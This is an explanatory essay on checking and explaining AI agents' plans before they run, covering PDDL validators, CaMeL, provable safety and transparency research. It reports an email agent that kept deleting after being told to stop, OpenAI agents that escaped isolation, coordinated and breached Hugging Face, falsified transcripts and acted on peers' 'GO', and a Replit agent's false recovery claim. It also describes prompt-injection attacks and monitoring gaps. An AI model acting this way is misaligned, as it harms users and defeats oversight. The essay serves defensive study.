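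Yue could see this happening. A screenshot of the exchange shows the agent's commands as they ran, and one included a note proposing to bin everything older than 15 February that was not on a list of emails to keep. Within about three minutes she asked what it was doing and told it three times to stop. It carried on, and she had to rush to the computer it was running on. Accounts of the damage differ. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records only that the agent reportedly tried to delete emails, while Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* says it deleted hundreds.

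Once the deletion began, Yue needed a stop command that worked from her phone. More visibility would not have helped, because she already knew what the agent was doing. The approval step was only a sentence in the conversation, so a plan could have saved the emails only if software outside the model had blocked every deletion until she answered.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, during a test of their ability to exploit security weaknesses. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), no human directed the attack. OpenAI had meant to keep most of the agents isolated from one another and from the internet. The agents got around both restrictions, set up a shared message board, and searched other companies' systems for anything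 that would help them pass the test. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

Some of the agents had noted in their written reasoning that the attack lay outside their task. One called it "arguably unauthorized" and then weighed that against the goal of finding a solution. OpenAI already had models monitoring such reasoning on many of its training runs and on most internal use of coding agents, but not on these tests.

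The intrusion into Hugging Face's servers began on 11 July, and OpenAI's security tools raised the alarm on 19 July. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have detected the first relevant activity and paged its security team more than a day before the breach. On that estimate, the warning would have come about nine days earlier.

The estimate should be treated with some care because it comes from OpenAI and concerns the monitoring in place at the end of August rather than in early July. When reviewing the transcripts, OpenAI also used hindsight to make its monitor better at spotting this type of behaviour. The transcripts themselves are imperfect evidence, since Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of those they evaluated. Still, the reasoning OpenAI has published is so blunt that a working monitor could hardly have missed all of it.

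It is less clear that anyone would have acted on the warning. In late May, an internal team had noticed an agent using an earlier message board, as well as some forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an earlier run of the same test. According to OpenAI's technical report, the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. A page to the security team in July might have got the same answer. OpenAI now expects anyone responding to a severe alert to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

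The breach had other causes besides the lack of visibility. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks before the incident, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during it. Agents that might have stopped and reported an impossible task kept trying riskier things instead. They were also running without the standing instructions and safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products. In a later experiment, running the agents in the ordinary ChatGPT harness, with its standing instructions, reduced their tendency to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold.

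A plan written when the agents began work would not have shown the attack, because they turned to Hugging Face only after getting stuck, and partly under one another's influence. Checking each action just before it runs looks more promising. OpenAI's Codex has an automatic reviewer, a second model that examines risky requests before the harness carries them out. OpenAI ran it on transcripts from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one. These experiments were preliminary. Unlike an alarm, such a reviewer can block an action without waiting for a person to respond.

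### How control weakens

Scharre divides control over an autonomous system into the ability to predict what it will do in its surroundings and the ability to correct it when it does something else. The damage it can do depends on how hazardous the task is and how long the correction takes. Operators who cannot see what a system intends are worse at predicting its behavior and tend to correct it later, because they take longer to notice that anything is wrong. Such a delay occurred at OpenAI. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered a security incident, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to find out whether OpenAI's data was affected. Three days after that, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were involved.

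People who discover a problem late have to diagnose it while the damage continues, and they may then do the wrong thing. The U.S. Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), which draws on some four decades of research, lists users' lower situation awareness, and the poorer performance that results, as one of the main difficulties with automation. An operator who relies on the agent for an explanation can also be misled if that explanation is wrong. The Replit agent's false statement about recovery nearly led SaaStr to give up on data it could restore. Seeing a plan beforehand would not have corrected that statement, but a page of documentation about backups would have.

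Showing operators more information can also slow their decisions. The Air Force's review found that decision aids had this effect, often without the hoped-for gain in accuracy. The Patriot crew had a minute to act, and another screen of explanation might have used up the time they needed to question the classification.

Operators may also come to trust an agent because it worked well under conditions different from those it later faces. *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, in The Daily Star, reports that Yue's agent gained her trust by working well on a test inbox for weeks. Those weeks were good evidence about small inboxes but gave her no information about what would happen in a conversation long enough for the harness to drop an instruction. Reading the agent's suggestions closely during that time would not have warned her, and if the suggestions were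 sensible, it would have made her trust the agent more.

Trust can also fall too low. Some of the pilots in Sarter and Woods's survey lost confidence in the flight director, a display that tells pilots how to steer, after it gave commands that seemed wrong or needlessly abrupt. If the commands were correct, those pilots may have gone on to ignore good advice. Experience seems to help. Among pilots new to computerised cockpits, 54% said they still did not understand some features of the 737-300's system, compared with 11% of those who had flown another computerised aircraft. The second group had only 19 pilots, however. An agent's operator may gain less from experience, because the developer can replace the model at any time and the same model can behave differently in a longer conversation.

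It is also hard to settle who is responsible for a failure when nobody saw the decision that led to it. *Perspectives on Human Error* describes how, in aviation, industry and medicine, people commonly blame the operators closest to an accident and conclude that the system otherwise worked as designed. Blame was more evenly spread in the Replit case. SaaStr asked whether the shared database was its own fault because it had not checked, while Masad wrote that such a deletion "should never be possible". An accepted plan would at least have recorded what SaaStr had agreed to.

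In early July, the OpenAI leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board, although other staff had seen agents using it. One agent wanted to run code on Hugging Face's systems but held back, noting in its reasoning that the task did not cover them. Another agent posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorisation and went ahead. No one at OpenAI was involved in the decision. The company has since said that it will make clear who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

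## How can a plan be written so that it can be checked before execution?

A person checking an agent's plan has to imagine what each step would do and notice what is missing. Software can do part of this work if the agent writes the plan in a language whose terms have exact meanings. Researchers first developed such languages for the planning programs that came before language models.

### States, actions and goals

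In symbolic planning, a state is a list of the facts that are true at a given moment. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before it can happen, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. The goal is a list of facts that must be true at the end. STRIPS, a planner that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson built in 1971, worked this way. In 1998 Drew McDermott and colleagues created a standard notation, the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), mainly so that planners could compete on the same problems.

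A PDDL description of the storage agent's work might define deletion like this:

```
(:action delete
  :parameters (?b - backup)
  :precondition (and (on-main ?b) (verified ?b))
  :effect (and (freed ?b) (not (on-main ?b))))
```

Here `?b` stands for any backup. The agent may delete a backup that is on the company's main storage and has a verified copy elsewhere. Afterwards, the backup is no longer on the main storage and the space is free.

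Call an action's preconditions *pre*, the facts it makes true *add*, and the facts it makes false *del*. The action can run in state *s* only if *s* contains everything in *pre*, and it then produces the new state

s′ = (s − del) ∪ add.

A plan is valid if each action can run in the state that the previous one leaves, and the final state satisfies the goal. A plan validator is a program that checks this from the first step to the last. Finding a valid plan can require a very large search, because the number of possible sequences multiplies with every added step, but checking one takes a single pass. People can therefore rely on a short validator that they understand, while taking the plan from a source they don't trust, such as a language model.

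### The storage plan in a validator

Suppose the engineer describes three actions to the validator:

| Action | Preconditions | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| copy | on-main | archived | – |
| verify | on-main, archived | verified | – |
| delete | on-main, verified | freed | on-main |

The goal is to free the space used by one backup, made in March. The agent's first plan is to copy the backup to a cheaper archive and then delete the original. The validator starts with the single fact *on-main*. The copy step can run, and it adds *archived*. The delete step requires *verified*, which is not in the state, so the validator rejects the plan at the second step and reports the missing fact.

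The agent then proposes to copy, verify and delete:

| After | Facts that are true |
|---|---|
| start | on-main |
| copy | on-main, archived |
| verify | on-main, archived, verified |
| delete | archived, verified, freed |

Every step can run and the last state contains *freed*, so the plan passes.

The storage system itself would delete an unverified backup, but the company chose to require, as a precondition, that a verified copy exist before any backup is deleted. This is a good rule because it protects the customer records missing from the live database, even though nobody knows that the March backup holds the only copy.

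The accepted plan can still do harm. Suppose a customer is suing the company, and a court has ordered it to keep the original files, with their dates, as evidence. The agent's copies have the same contents but carry the date of copying, so deleting the originals would violate the order. The model contains no facts about legal duties, so the validator cannot distinguish a lawful deletion from an unlawful one. It can accept a harmful plan if its model or rules are wrong or incomplete.

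The engineer could add a fact called *on-hold* and forbid the deletion of any backup that has it. This works only if somebody marks every affected backup, because PDDL normally treats a fact missing from the starting state as false, so a backup the lawyers forgot could be deleted. A safer version allows deletion only if a backup has a fact called *cleared*, which the legal department must enter for each one. A forgotten backup is then kept, though the agent can't free any space until the legal department clears a backup. An engineer who didn't know about the lawsuit would probably not have written either version.

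The validator also doesn't check whether actions will have the effects the model gives them. In the model, verifying a copy always succeeds. On real storage the copy may be damaged, and the agent must then not proceed to the deletion, even though it is the next step of an approved plan. Some component therefore has to check the facts again while the plan runs.

### Checking plans for spacecraft

Some plan languages for spaceflight build those tests into the plan. Researchers at NASA and Carnegie Mellon University developed one called PLEXIL, the Plan Execution Interchange Language. A PLEXIL plan is a tree of nodes. Each node has conditions that determine when it starts, ends, repeats or is skipped, and others that must hold before, during or after it runs. A node for driving to a rock might require the rover's tilt to stay below a limit. If the tilt exceeds the limit, the node fails, and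 the plan can specify what to do next, such as stopping to wait for instructions. The language is also deterministic, so the same plan always responds to the same sequence of events in the same way. Engineers can therefore use simulation to learn exactly how a plan would handle any sequence of events they think to test.

Teams that run Mars rovers have to check plans in advance because a signal takes about twenty minutes to arrive, which is too long to steer a rover in real time. Human drivers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) have instead laid out each route as a series of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, and sent the whole plan at once.

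In December 2025 the Perseverance rover drove two routes that Claude, Anthropic's language model, had planned. According to NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), the model used orbital images and slope data to identify bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, then generated a continuous path with waypoints. It wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, a notation developed for earlier Mars rovers, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*. Before sending the commands, engineers ran them through a "digital twin", a virtual replica of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables. Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December.

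The engineers also changed the plan slightly by hand. Ground-level images, which Claude had not seen, showed them the sand ripples on either side of a narrow corridor more clearly, so they divided that part of the route more precisely. Sand can permanently trap a rover, as it did Spirit in 2009.

Two successful drives are little evidence of how often Claude's routes would fail, but they show how favourable the conditions for advance checking can be. JPL had decades of experience and an accurate replica of the single, slow machine it was controlling. Nobody was trying to mislead the rover. Even so, the waypoints did not determine every movement, because Perseverance steers itself around obstacles between them.

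### From a request to a formal plan

A language model can translate an ordinary request into a PDDL goal and leave a conventional planner to find the steps, or it can write the steps itself and submit them to a validator. In both cases, the model can mistranslate the request. If the engineer asks for two terabytes of free space and the model writes a goal that deletes every backup, the validator will pass a plan that deletes them all, because the plan meets the stated goal. A person should therefore read the goal, which is shorter than the plan.

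In *Guardians of the Agents*, the computer scientist Erik Meijer starts from the danger of giving agents tools whose effects may be irreversible. He argues in a later talk, *Return of the Theorem* (2026), that no action should run until software has formally verified that it is safe. The proposed system would use SMT solvers to check an agent's plans against a company's business rules, written in logic. SMT solvers are programs that determine whether any combination of values could make a set of logical statements true.

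A solver can check cases that nobody has listed. Suppose a plan deletes any backup more than ninety days old, and a rule forbids deleting a backup on legal hold. The solver looks for a possible backup that meets the plan's condition and breaks the rule. It finds one that is 91 days old and on hold, so the plan fails the check even if no such backup exists today. Adding "and not on hold" to the plan's condition removes the counterexample. The solver would not catch this problem if the company had never written the rule about legal holds.

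### Writing the plan before reading anything

Researchers have tested formal plans for language models mostly against prompt injection, an attack in which somebody hides an instruction in text that the agent will read. A language-model agent normally adds the contents of each file it reads to its prompt, so it may obey a file that tells it to delete all the backups. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, argue that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, nothing in that text should be able to trigger a consequential action. One of their remedies is to have the agent commit to a plan before it reads untrusted text. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) describes a version in which software checks the plan against security policies before anything runs, and the plan cannot change afterwards.

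CaMeL, a system that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, writes the plan as a computer program. It builds on Simon Willison's idea of splitting the agent between two language models. A privileged model receives the user's request and a description of the tools, and writes the program. A quarantined model reads the files, emails and web pages, but has no tools and can only return answers to the program. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and can block a tool call that breaks a policy, such as emailing private data to someone not allowed to read it.

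For part of the storage job, the program might be:

```
for f in storage.list(older_than_days=90):
    answer = ask_reader("Is this file a log?", f)
    if answer == "yes":
        storage.compress(f)
```

This program has no line that deletes anything, so it cannot delete a file or anything else, whatever the files contain. An engineer can confirm this in seconds without predicting how a neural network will behave. An attacker who controls a file can still make the quarantined model mislabel it as a log. According to *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), an injection in such a design cannot add a call to the plan, but it can cause a wrong answer, which the plan then uses.

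Wrong answers do more damage when the plan contains riskier branches. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. They found that an attacker could place a fake cookie notice in an advertisement. Because the plan already included a step for dismissing cookie notices, the agent clicked the fake one and landed on the attacker's site. They call this branch steering because the attacker chooses among paths that the plan allows.

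A plan can also be so broad that fixing it in advance barely limits what the agent can do. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL on a banking task that told it to read a file and follow the instructions inside. The privileged model wrote a loop with an instruction for each tool, so the file's contents could determine which actions were taken. With CaMeL's policy checks switched off, two attacks succeeded this way. Someone inspecting that program would have learned only that the agent might do anything its tools allowed.

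CaMeL was designed to defend against attackers, but it also helps with ordinary mistakes because its interpreter runs the same program that the operator can inspect. At PocketOS or SaaStr, a program with no deletion in it would have stopped with an error instead of wiping the live database. However, CaMeL can write a new program after an error, and the operator would have to check that one too. CaMeL also doesn't stop the privileged model from writing "delete every backup more than ninety days old" into the original program, so a person or a rule still has to catch that.

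Foerster and colleagues point out that people could inspect or approve such plans before they run. But their plans averaged 213 lines with about 40 branches, because a planner that cannot see the screen has to prepare for whatever might be on it. About half of each plan was fallbacks that a given run never used. Plans like these would still have to be made understandable to the people who approve them.

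### When the checker has gaps

The software that enforces a plan can have faults. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter marked a variable as secret only when the program changed it. A program could therefore reveal whether a bank balance was above some threshold by leaving a variable unchanged. CaMeL's information tracking also did not cover the rewriting of a program after a failure, so an attacker could use repeated failures to extract a secret one bit at a time. They built a replacement and proved its security properties in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

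Checking one agent's plan can also miss an attack when agents give each other work. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes three agents, each protected by CaMeL, that were asked to send a summary of some job applications on Slack. An attacker had planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent and the database agent both kept to their plans. But the coordinator passed the summary to the notification agent as part of a request, and that agent treats requests as trusted, so it wrote a plan that included the email. An operator who had approved the coordinator's plan would have seen nothing wrong with it. The paper's solution is to send instructions and data through separate channels. In its tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and never with the separate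 channels.

How easily a plan can be checked also depends on the language it is written in. CaMeL's programs use a subset of Python, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that features such as exceptions make them hard to analyse before they run. It recommends a purpose-built language with simple conditions and loops that cannot run forever. Such a language would be closer to PDDL, and the agent could express less in it.

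### The cost in completed tasks

An agent that commits to a plan before looking at anything will fail at some jobs it could otherwise do. *SecureClaw* (2026) used AgentDojo, a standard test of office, banking and travel tasks, to compare CaMeL with a rival defence that lets the agent choose each step as it goes. None of the 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only half as many ordinary tasks as the rival. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) contains 60 tasks in which the agent learns something along the way that changes what it has to do. CaMeL completed none of them with any of four language models.

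| Source | Test | Completed by an agent that chooses as it goes | Completed with a plan fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SecureClaw* | 97 AgentDojo tasks with no attack | 59 | 29 |
| Foerster and colleagues | 109 computer tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had already solved | 109 | 31 at the first attempt, 62 within five |
| Li and colleagues | 60 tasks that need replanning, with GPT-4o | 32 | 0 |

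Some of these comparisons are harsher than necessary. Foerster and colleagues chose tasks that the unrestricted agent had already completed, and it might well fail a few on a second run. But five attempts offer little reassurance when a single attempt can delete something. Li and colleagues told every agent to finish without asking the user for confirmation. An agent that could submit a revised plan for approval would presumably have done better than zero, but it would have interrupted someone each time.

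The result on the 60 tasks also shows how much the choice of test matters. According to Li and colleagues, only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require replanning. Anyone could write down beforehand the two steps needed to pay a bill from a named file, but not the steps needed to find out why a database query returns nothing.

CaMeL lowers an agent's success rate less when the underlying model is stronger. On a test in which one agent delegates to four specialists, Peters-Gill and colleagues found an average drop of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Those two models also resisted nearly all the attacks without any protection, though the researchers caution that this may be because the benchmark's attacks are weak.

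Better design can also help an agent complete its tasks with policy checks on. With GPT-5.2 on AgentDojo's banking tasks, Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL completed 32 of 48 runs with its policy checks off and 18 with them on. Their own agent completed 36 with its checks always on. This agent first tries out its program in an artificial copy of the bank. Before it reads anything, the program can also declare that it will rely on a particular piece of untrusted data, and an inspector can see that declaration. The attacker succeeded in two of 1,296 runs under attack. In both, the agent's task was to make the payment specified in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a false request.

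A less demanding alternative is to give up the advance plan and check each action against fixed rules just before it runs. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) tested this on recorded runs of GPT-4o. The share of successful attacks fell from 47.7% to 11.1%, and the agent completed only one fewer ordinary task. Like limits on permissions, this approach suits an operator who can name the actions to prevent. However, it doesn't show what the agent is working toward, and a series of permitted actions can still produce a result the operator would have refused.

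### Provable guarantees

David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed the most ambitious form of advance checking in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). In their scheme, a world model describes mathematically how an AI system affects the outside world, a specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model. In the storage example, the table of actions is a tiny world model, the rule about verified copies is the specification, and the validator is the verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend this to actions with uncertain results, where the proof might set an upper limit on the probability of harm.

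The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency backed the idea with £59 million for a programme called Safeguarded AI. It aimed to use AI to help build the models and proofs, and to produce a "gatekeeper" that would let another AI system act only within proven limits in a specific setting, such as an electricity grid.

Later proofs for language-model agents cover much less. Garby and colleagues proved that untrusted data cannot influence protected actions except where the program has openly declared it. Their world model includes only a program and the labels on its data, not customers, courts or money. Labels on data cannot express whether a bill is genuine. The proof holds even in the two runs where the agent paid the attacker, because the program had declared that it would trust the file.

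Critics of provable safety object that nobody has an adequate world model for open-ended tasks, and that a proof doesn't cover anything the model leaves out. Suppose a proof shows that, if the model is right, the chance of losing a record is at most one in a million. If there is also a 1% chance that the model leaves out something important, the overall chance of losing a record could be as high as 0.01 + 0.000001, or about 1%. Making the proven limit a thousand times lower would hardly change this total, so the effort should go into improving the model.

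Supporters reasonably reply that a model need not predict exactly what will happen, as long as it allows for everything that could. If it isn't known whether the lawyers need a backup, the model can treat both cases as possible, and the verifier can approve only plans that are acceptable in both. The system can also watch for observations that the model rules out, and stop when one occurs. But the more possibilities the model allows, the fewer useful actions the verifier can approve, and the agent again leaves work undone. Watching for such observations would not have helped with the court order, because everything on the storage system would have gone as the model predicted.

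The objection seems right for agents with few limits on what they can do, but much weaker for agents that work in a confined setting. An engineer and a lawyer could probably write a usable model for an agent that can only access the company's own storage. If the agent also answered customers' emails, they would need to model the customers too.

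## How can a plan be explained to the person who must approve it?

People judge a plan by their own understanding of the task, which may differ from the agent's, so a good plan can look like a mistake. Suppose the storage agent proposes to copy the March backup to an outside service, archive C, then verify the copy and delete the original. The engineer remembers archive A as the cheapest place to store old files and is inclined to refuse. But archive A has since raised its prices, and only the agent has the new price list.

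A bad plan can look right for the same reason. Deleting every backup more than ninety days old looks like sensible maintenance to an engineer who believes the live database is complete.

Planning researchers use the term "mental model" for the person's beliefs about what the agent can do, the starting situation and the agent's goal. Much of the theory of explaining plans to people comes from Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University.

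### Explicable, legible and predictable plans

*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) distinguishes three properties that might all be called "easy to understand". In its examples, a robot crosses a grid while a person watches.

A plan is explicable if it is close to what the person expects. An observer who expects a robot to head straight for its goal will find a detour inexplicable if they haven't considered that its outstretched arm might hit a wall. A plan's explicability score depends on its distance from the nearest plan the person expects, which might be measured by the difference in cost or in the actions used.

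Behaviour is legible if it reduces the person's uncertainty about what the agent is trying to do. If the grid has three possible goals, a robot behaves legibly by turning early towards one of them, because starting along a route that leads to all three would leave the observer as uncertain as before.

Behaviour is predictable if the actions so far leave few ways to reach the goal. The predictability score is inversely proportional to the number of ways left, so a first move that leaves one scores four times as high as a first move that leaves four. An observer may be able to predict the rest of a robot's detour once it has begun and still find the detour odd.

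Explicability matters most for someone approving a complete plan in advance, because they can already see the remaining steps. But it measures only how well the plan matches their expectations. "Delete every backup more than ninety days old" would score very well with this engineer, and an operator who questioned only surprising plans would approve it.

### Correcting the person's model

When a good plan looks wrong to the person, the agent can tell them which of their beliefs to change. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) treats choosing what to say as a search problem. It represents the agent's and the person's models of the task in PDDL, a planning language, so that each model is a list of facts about the starting state, the goal, and each action's conditions, effects and cost. An explanation is a set of corrections that bring the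 person's list closer to the agent's.

Let cost(π, M) be the cost of plan π according to model M, and let best(M) be the cost of the cheapest plan that reaches the goal in that model. A plan that does not work in a model has infinite cost there. The agent's plan is the best one in its own model, but not in the engineer's:

cost(π, agent) = best(agent)

cost(π, engineer) > best(engineer)

The agent then looks for the smallest set of corrections, E, that makes the plan the best one in the corrected model:

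cost(π, engineer + E) = best(engineer + E)

In the storage example, suppose the two models differ in four places. In both, keeping the March backup in archive C costs $40 a year.

| Fact | Engineer's model | Agent's model |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost in archive A | $20 | $90 |
| Yearly cost in archive B | $30 | $60 |
| Location of archive C | same country | abroad |
| Time needed to verify a copy | one hour | two hours |

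The search starts from the engineer's model and tries corrections singly, then in pairs:

| Corrections made | Cost in A | Cost in B | Cost in C | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20 | $30 | $40 | A |
| Price of A | $90 | $30 | $40 | B |
| Price of B | $20 | $60 | $40 | A |
| Both prices | $90 | $60 | $40 | C |

Correcting the location or the verification time does not change the ranking. To understand why the agent chose C, the engineer therefore needs to know only that archive A now costs $90 and archive B costs $60. Chakraborti and colleagues call this smallest sufficient explanation a minimally complete explanation.

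One of those facts might have changed the engineer's decision, though, because moving the backup abroad may break the law if it contains personal data. The search left this fact out because the model compares plans only by cost. An explanation can therefore be complete in the technical sense and still omit the reason to refuse. Sending the engineer every difference between the models would fix the problem in this example, but with real models the list could be very long.

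The method also brings the engineer's model closer to the agent's, which may be wrong. When the agent proposes to delete the old backups, neither model includes the fact that records are missing from the live database, so the agent has no correction to offer. Chakraborti and colleagues allow for a conversation in which the person corrects the agent instead, but somebody has to know about the missing records. Their algorithm also assumes that the agent already has the person's model and that the person can work out the best plan as well as a computer can.

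An empirical study by Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018), also called *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, tested the idea on 27 people who played the commander of a rescue robot. Each player saw 12 maps of a damaged building, drawn before rubble blocked some routes, and had to say whether the robot's route was the best one or merely workable. Players gained 50 points for a right answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost five for asking for an explanation. Players who asked for an explanation overwhelmingly gave the right answer.

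This is good evidence that people can use such corrections to recognise a good route. The game didn't test whether they would reject a harmful one, because every route in it was workable, although the researchers had warned of a 400-point penalty for accepting an unworkable route.

In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) showed 30 people plans for a robot that moves balls between rooms. When half the plans were wrong, participants judged an average of 1.52 out of two plans correctly without an explanation and 1.76 with one. But the explanation stated whether the plan was correct and, if not, what was wrong with it, so an operator given one would hardly need to judge the plan at all. Even with these explanations, participants misjudged about one plan in eight.

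### Explaining an odd plan or choosing an expected one

An agent can also avoid explanations by choosing the plan that the person expects. In the storage case, that means paying $90 for archive A. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, have the planner weigh the two costs against each other. It considers plans that would look best to the person after some set of corrections E, and picks the one with the lowest value of

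|E| + α × (cost(π, agent) − best(agent)).

Here |E| is the number of corrections and α is a weight that the designer chooses. A high α makes the agent choose the cheap plan and explain it, while a low α makes it do what the person expects. In the storage example, 1/α is the amount in dollars that the agent would spend to avoid making one correction. The table gives the total cost in dollars for three such amounts:

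| Choice | Corrections needed | Extra yearly cost | Total at $10 per correction | Total at $25 | Total at $40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive C | 2 | $0 | **$20** | $50 | $80 |
| Archive B | 1 | $20 | $30 | **$45** | $60 |
| Archive A | 0 | $50 | $50 | $50 | **$50** |

When each correction costs $25, the agent chooses a compromise that neither side would have chosen alone. It tells the engineer archive A's new price and uses archive B, which the engineer still believes costs $30.

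The rescue game had the same pattern. The robot's lowest-cost routes had a cost of 5.5 on average and needed 2.5 corrections. The routes that players expected had a cost of 16 and needed none, and the compromises had a cost of 8.5 and needed one. Players still asked for an explanation about a third of the time when the route was the best one on their own map, perhaps because checking even an expected route takes effort and a mistake was expensive.

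An agent that conforms to expectations can leave an operator who wants control with false beliefs, a drawback the formula omits. If the agent uses archive A without mentioning that its price has gone up, the engineer will approve the plan and make the next storage decision still believing the old price.

### "Why not do B instead?"

A person who questions a plan usually has an alternative in mind. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) calls such questions contrastive and the alternative a foil. These questions are useful even when the person has all the facts right, because people can't compare as many possible plans as a computer can.

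A planner can answer the engineer's question by treating it as an extra constraint, the approach used in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021). If the engineer asks "Why not archive A?", the planner adds a rule that the copy must go to archive A, plans again, and compares the results. The new plan costs $90 a year instead of $40, so the agent answers that using archive A would cost $50 a year more. It can leave out the price of archive B, because the engineer didn't ask about it.

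*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025) lists several types of questions that a planner can handle in this way. A user can ask the planner to replace one action with another, ban an action, or require that something happen before a certain time. Other questions need a different method. For example, a planner can explain why the plan includes verification by tracing a chain of causes, in which verification makes deletion possible and deletion frees the space.

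All these answers come from the agent's own model. If someone asked "Why not keep the old backups?", the answer would be that keeping them doesn't free the space. This is true, but it leaves out the important problem, the lost records, because the model contains nothing about them. A contrastive question is most useful to an engineer who already has a suspicion to test.

People also find it hard to think of questions. Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, noticed this in a pilot study and had a language model suggest some. In their main experiment, 131 people had 15 minutes to plan a family's afternoon. There wasn't enough time in the afternoon for all 19 activities, so participants looked for the combination worth the most points. Sixty-five chose questions from a fixed menu and got answers in standard wording. The other 66 could type their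 own questions or pick a suggested one. In both groups, conventional algorithms worked out which activities conflicted, and the language model only translated between their output and ordinary English.

| | Menu | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, out of a possible 27 | 20.5 | 20.8 |
| Participants who reached 27 | 9 of 65 | 10 of 66 |
| Average number of questions asked | 22.8 | 11.4 |

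The language-model group rated the explanations as significantly more helpful, but the difference in scores was well within chance. Within that group, people who asked more questions tended to score higher, though motivation may explain both. The model interpreted 91 of 100 sampled questions correctly. Fouilhé and colleagues did not measure whether its summaries of the answers were accurate, which would matter a lot to someone approving a plan based on them. Participants chose between goals and never saw the plans themselves, so the study is better evidence about exploring options than about catching a bad step.

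### What to show, and how much

Some designers put the explanation on the screen from the start instead of waiting for a question. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, proposed a model for this at the US Army Research Laboratory. Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening around them, what it means and what will happen next. The transparency model has three matching levels, which Chen, Barnes and colleagues summarise as the agent's current actions and plans, its reasoning, and its projection of future outcomes. For the storage agent, the display might read:

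1. Copying the March backup to archive C, then deleting the original.
2. Archive C is the cheapest of the three archives at current prices.
3. The space will be free by Friday, and restoring a file will take a day instead of an hour.

The third level probably helps an approver most, because people object to consequences more readily than to commands. An engineer who saw nothing wrong with archive C might well reject the plan after learning that restoring a file from it takes a day.

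Joseph Mercado and colleagues tested the model in 2016 with people directing several kinds of unmanned vehicle. For each mission, an agent recommended a first-choice plan and a backup. Participants completed eight missions at each of three levels of display detail. In three of the eight, the first choice was wrong because the agent had not taken into account outside information, such as the commander's intentions. As the display added reasoning and then projections, participants became better at using the agent's good recommendations and rejecting its bad ones. Their workload and response times did not increase.

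That is encouraging, and the design is close to real approval because the agent lacked a fact it needed. But the participants had access to that fact, unlike the engineer in the storage case.

In a later systematic review of 17 experiments, Koen van de Merwe, Steven Mallam and Salman Nazir also found that transparency had a promising effect on performance, without extra mental workload, when people respond to an agent's proposals. Results varied with the task and the display. Chen, Barnes and colleagues report that people performed better with more transparent agents and judged them more trustworthy, though the added trust is welcome only if the agents deserve it.

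More detail can also make people less careful. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) examines how the amount of reasoning an agent shows affects complacency, the tendency to accept what a machine proposes without checking. In a related 2016 study, Wright's team had people guide a convoy with help from a route-planning agent that was right about two-thirds of the time. Participants who saw the agent's reasoning did better than those who saw none and were less inclined to accept bad advice. When participants were given still more information about the reasoning, they did worse and became more likely again to accept advice uncritically.

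A more basic objection is that reading explanations takes attention, which people use automation to save. An operator who spends an hour understanding a plan that would have taken an hour to write has saved no time. The Army laboratory itself warns, in *Army scientists improve human-agent teaming by making AI agents more transparent* (2018), against overwhelming people "with too much information and burden".

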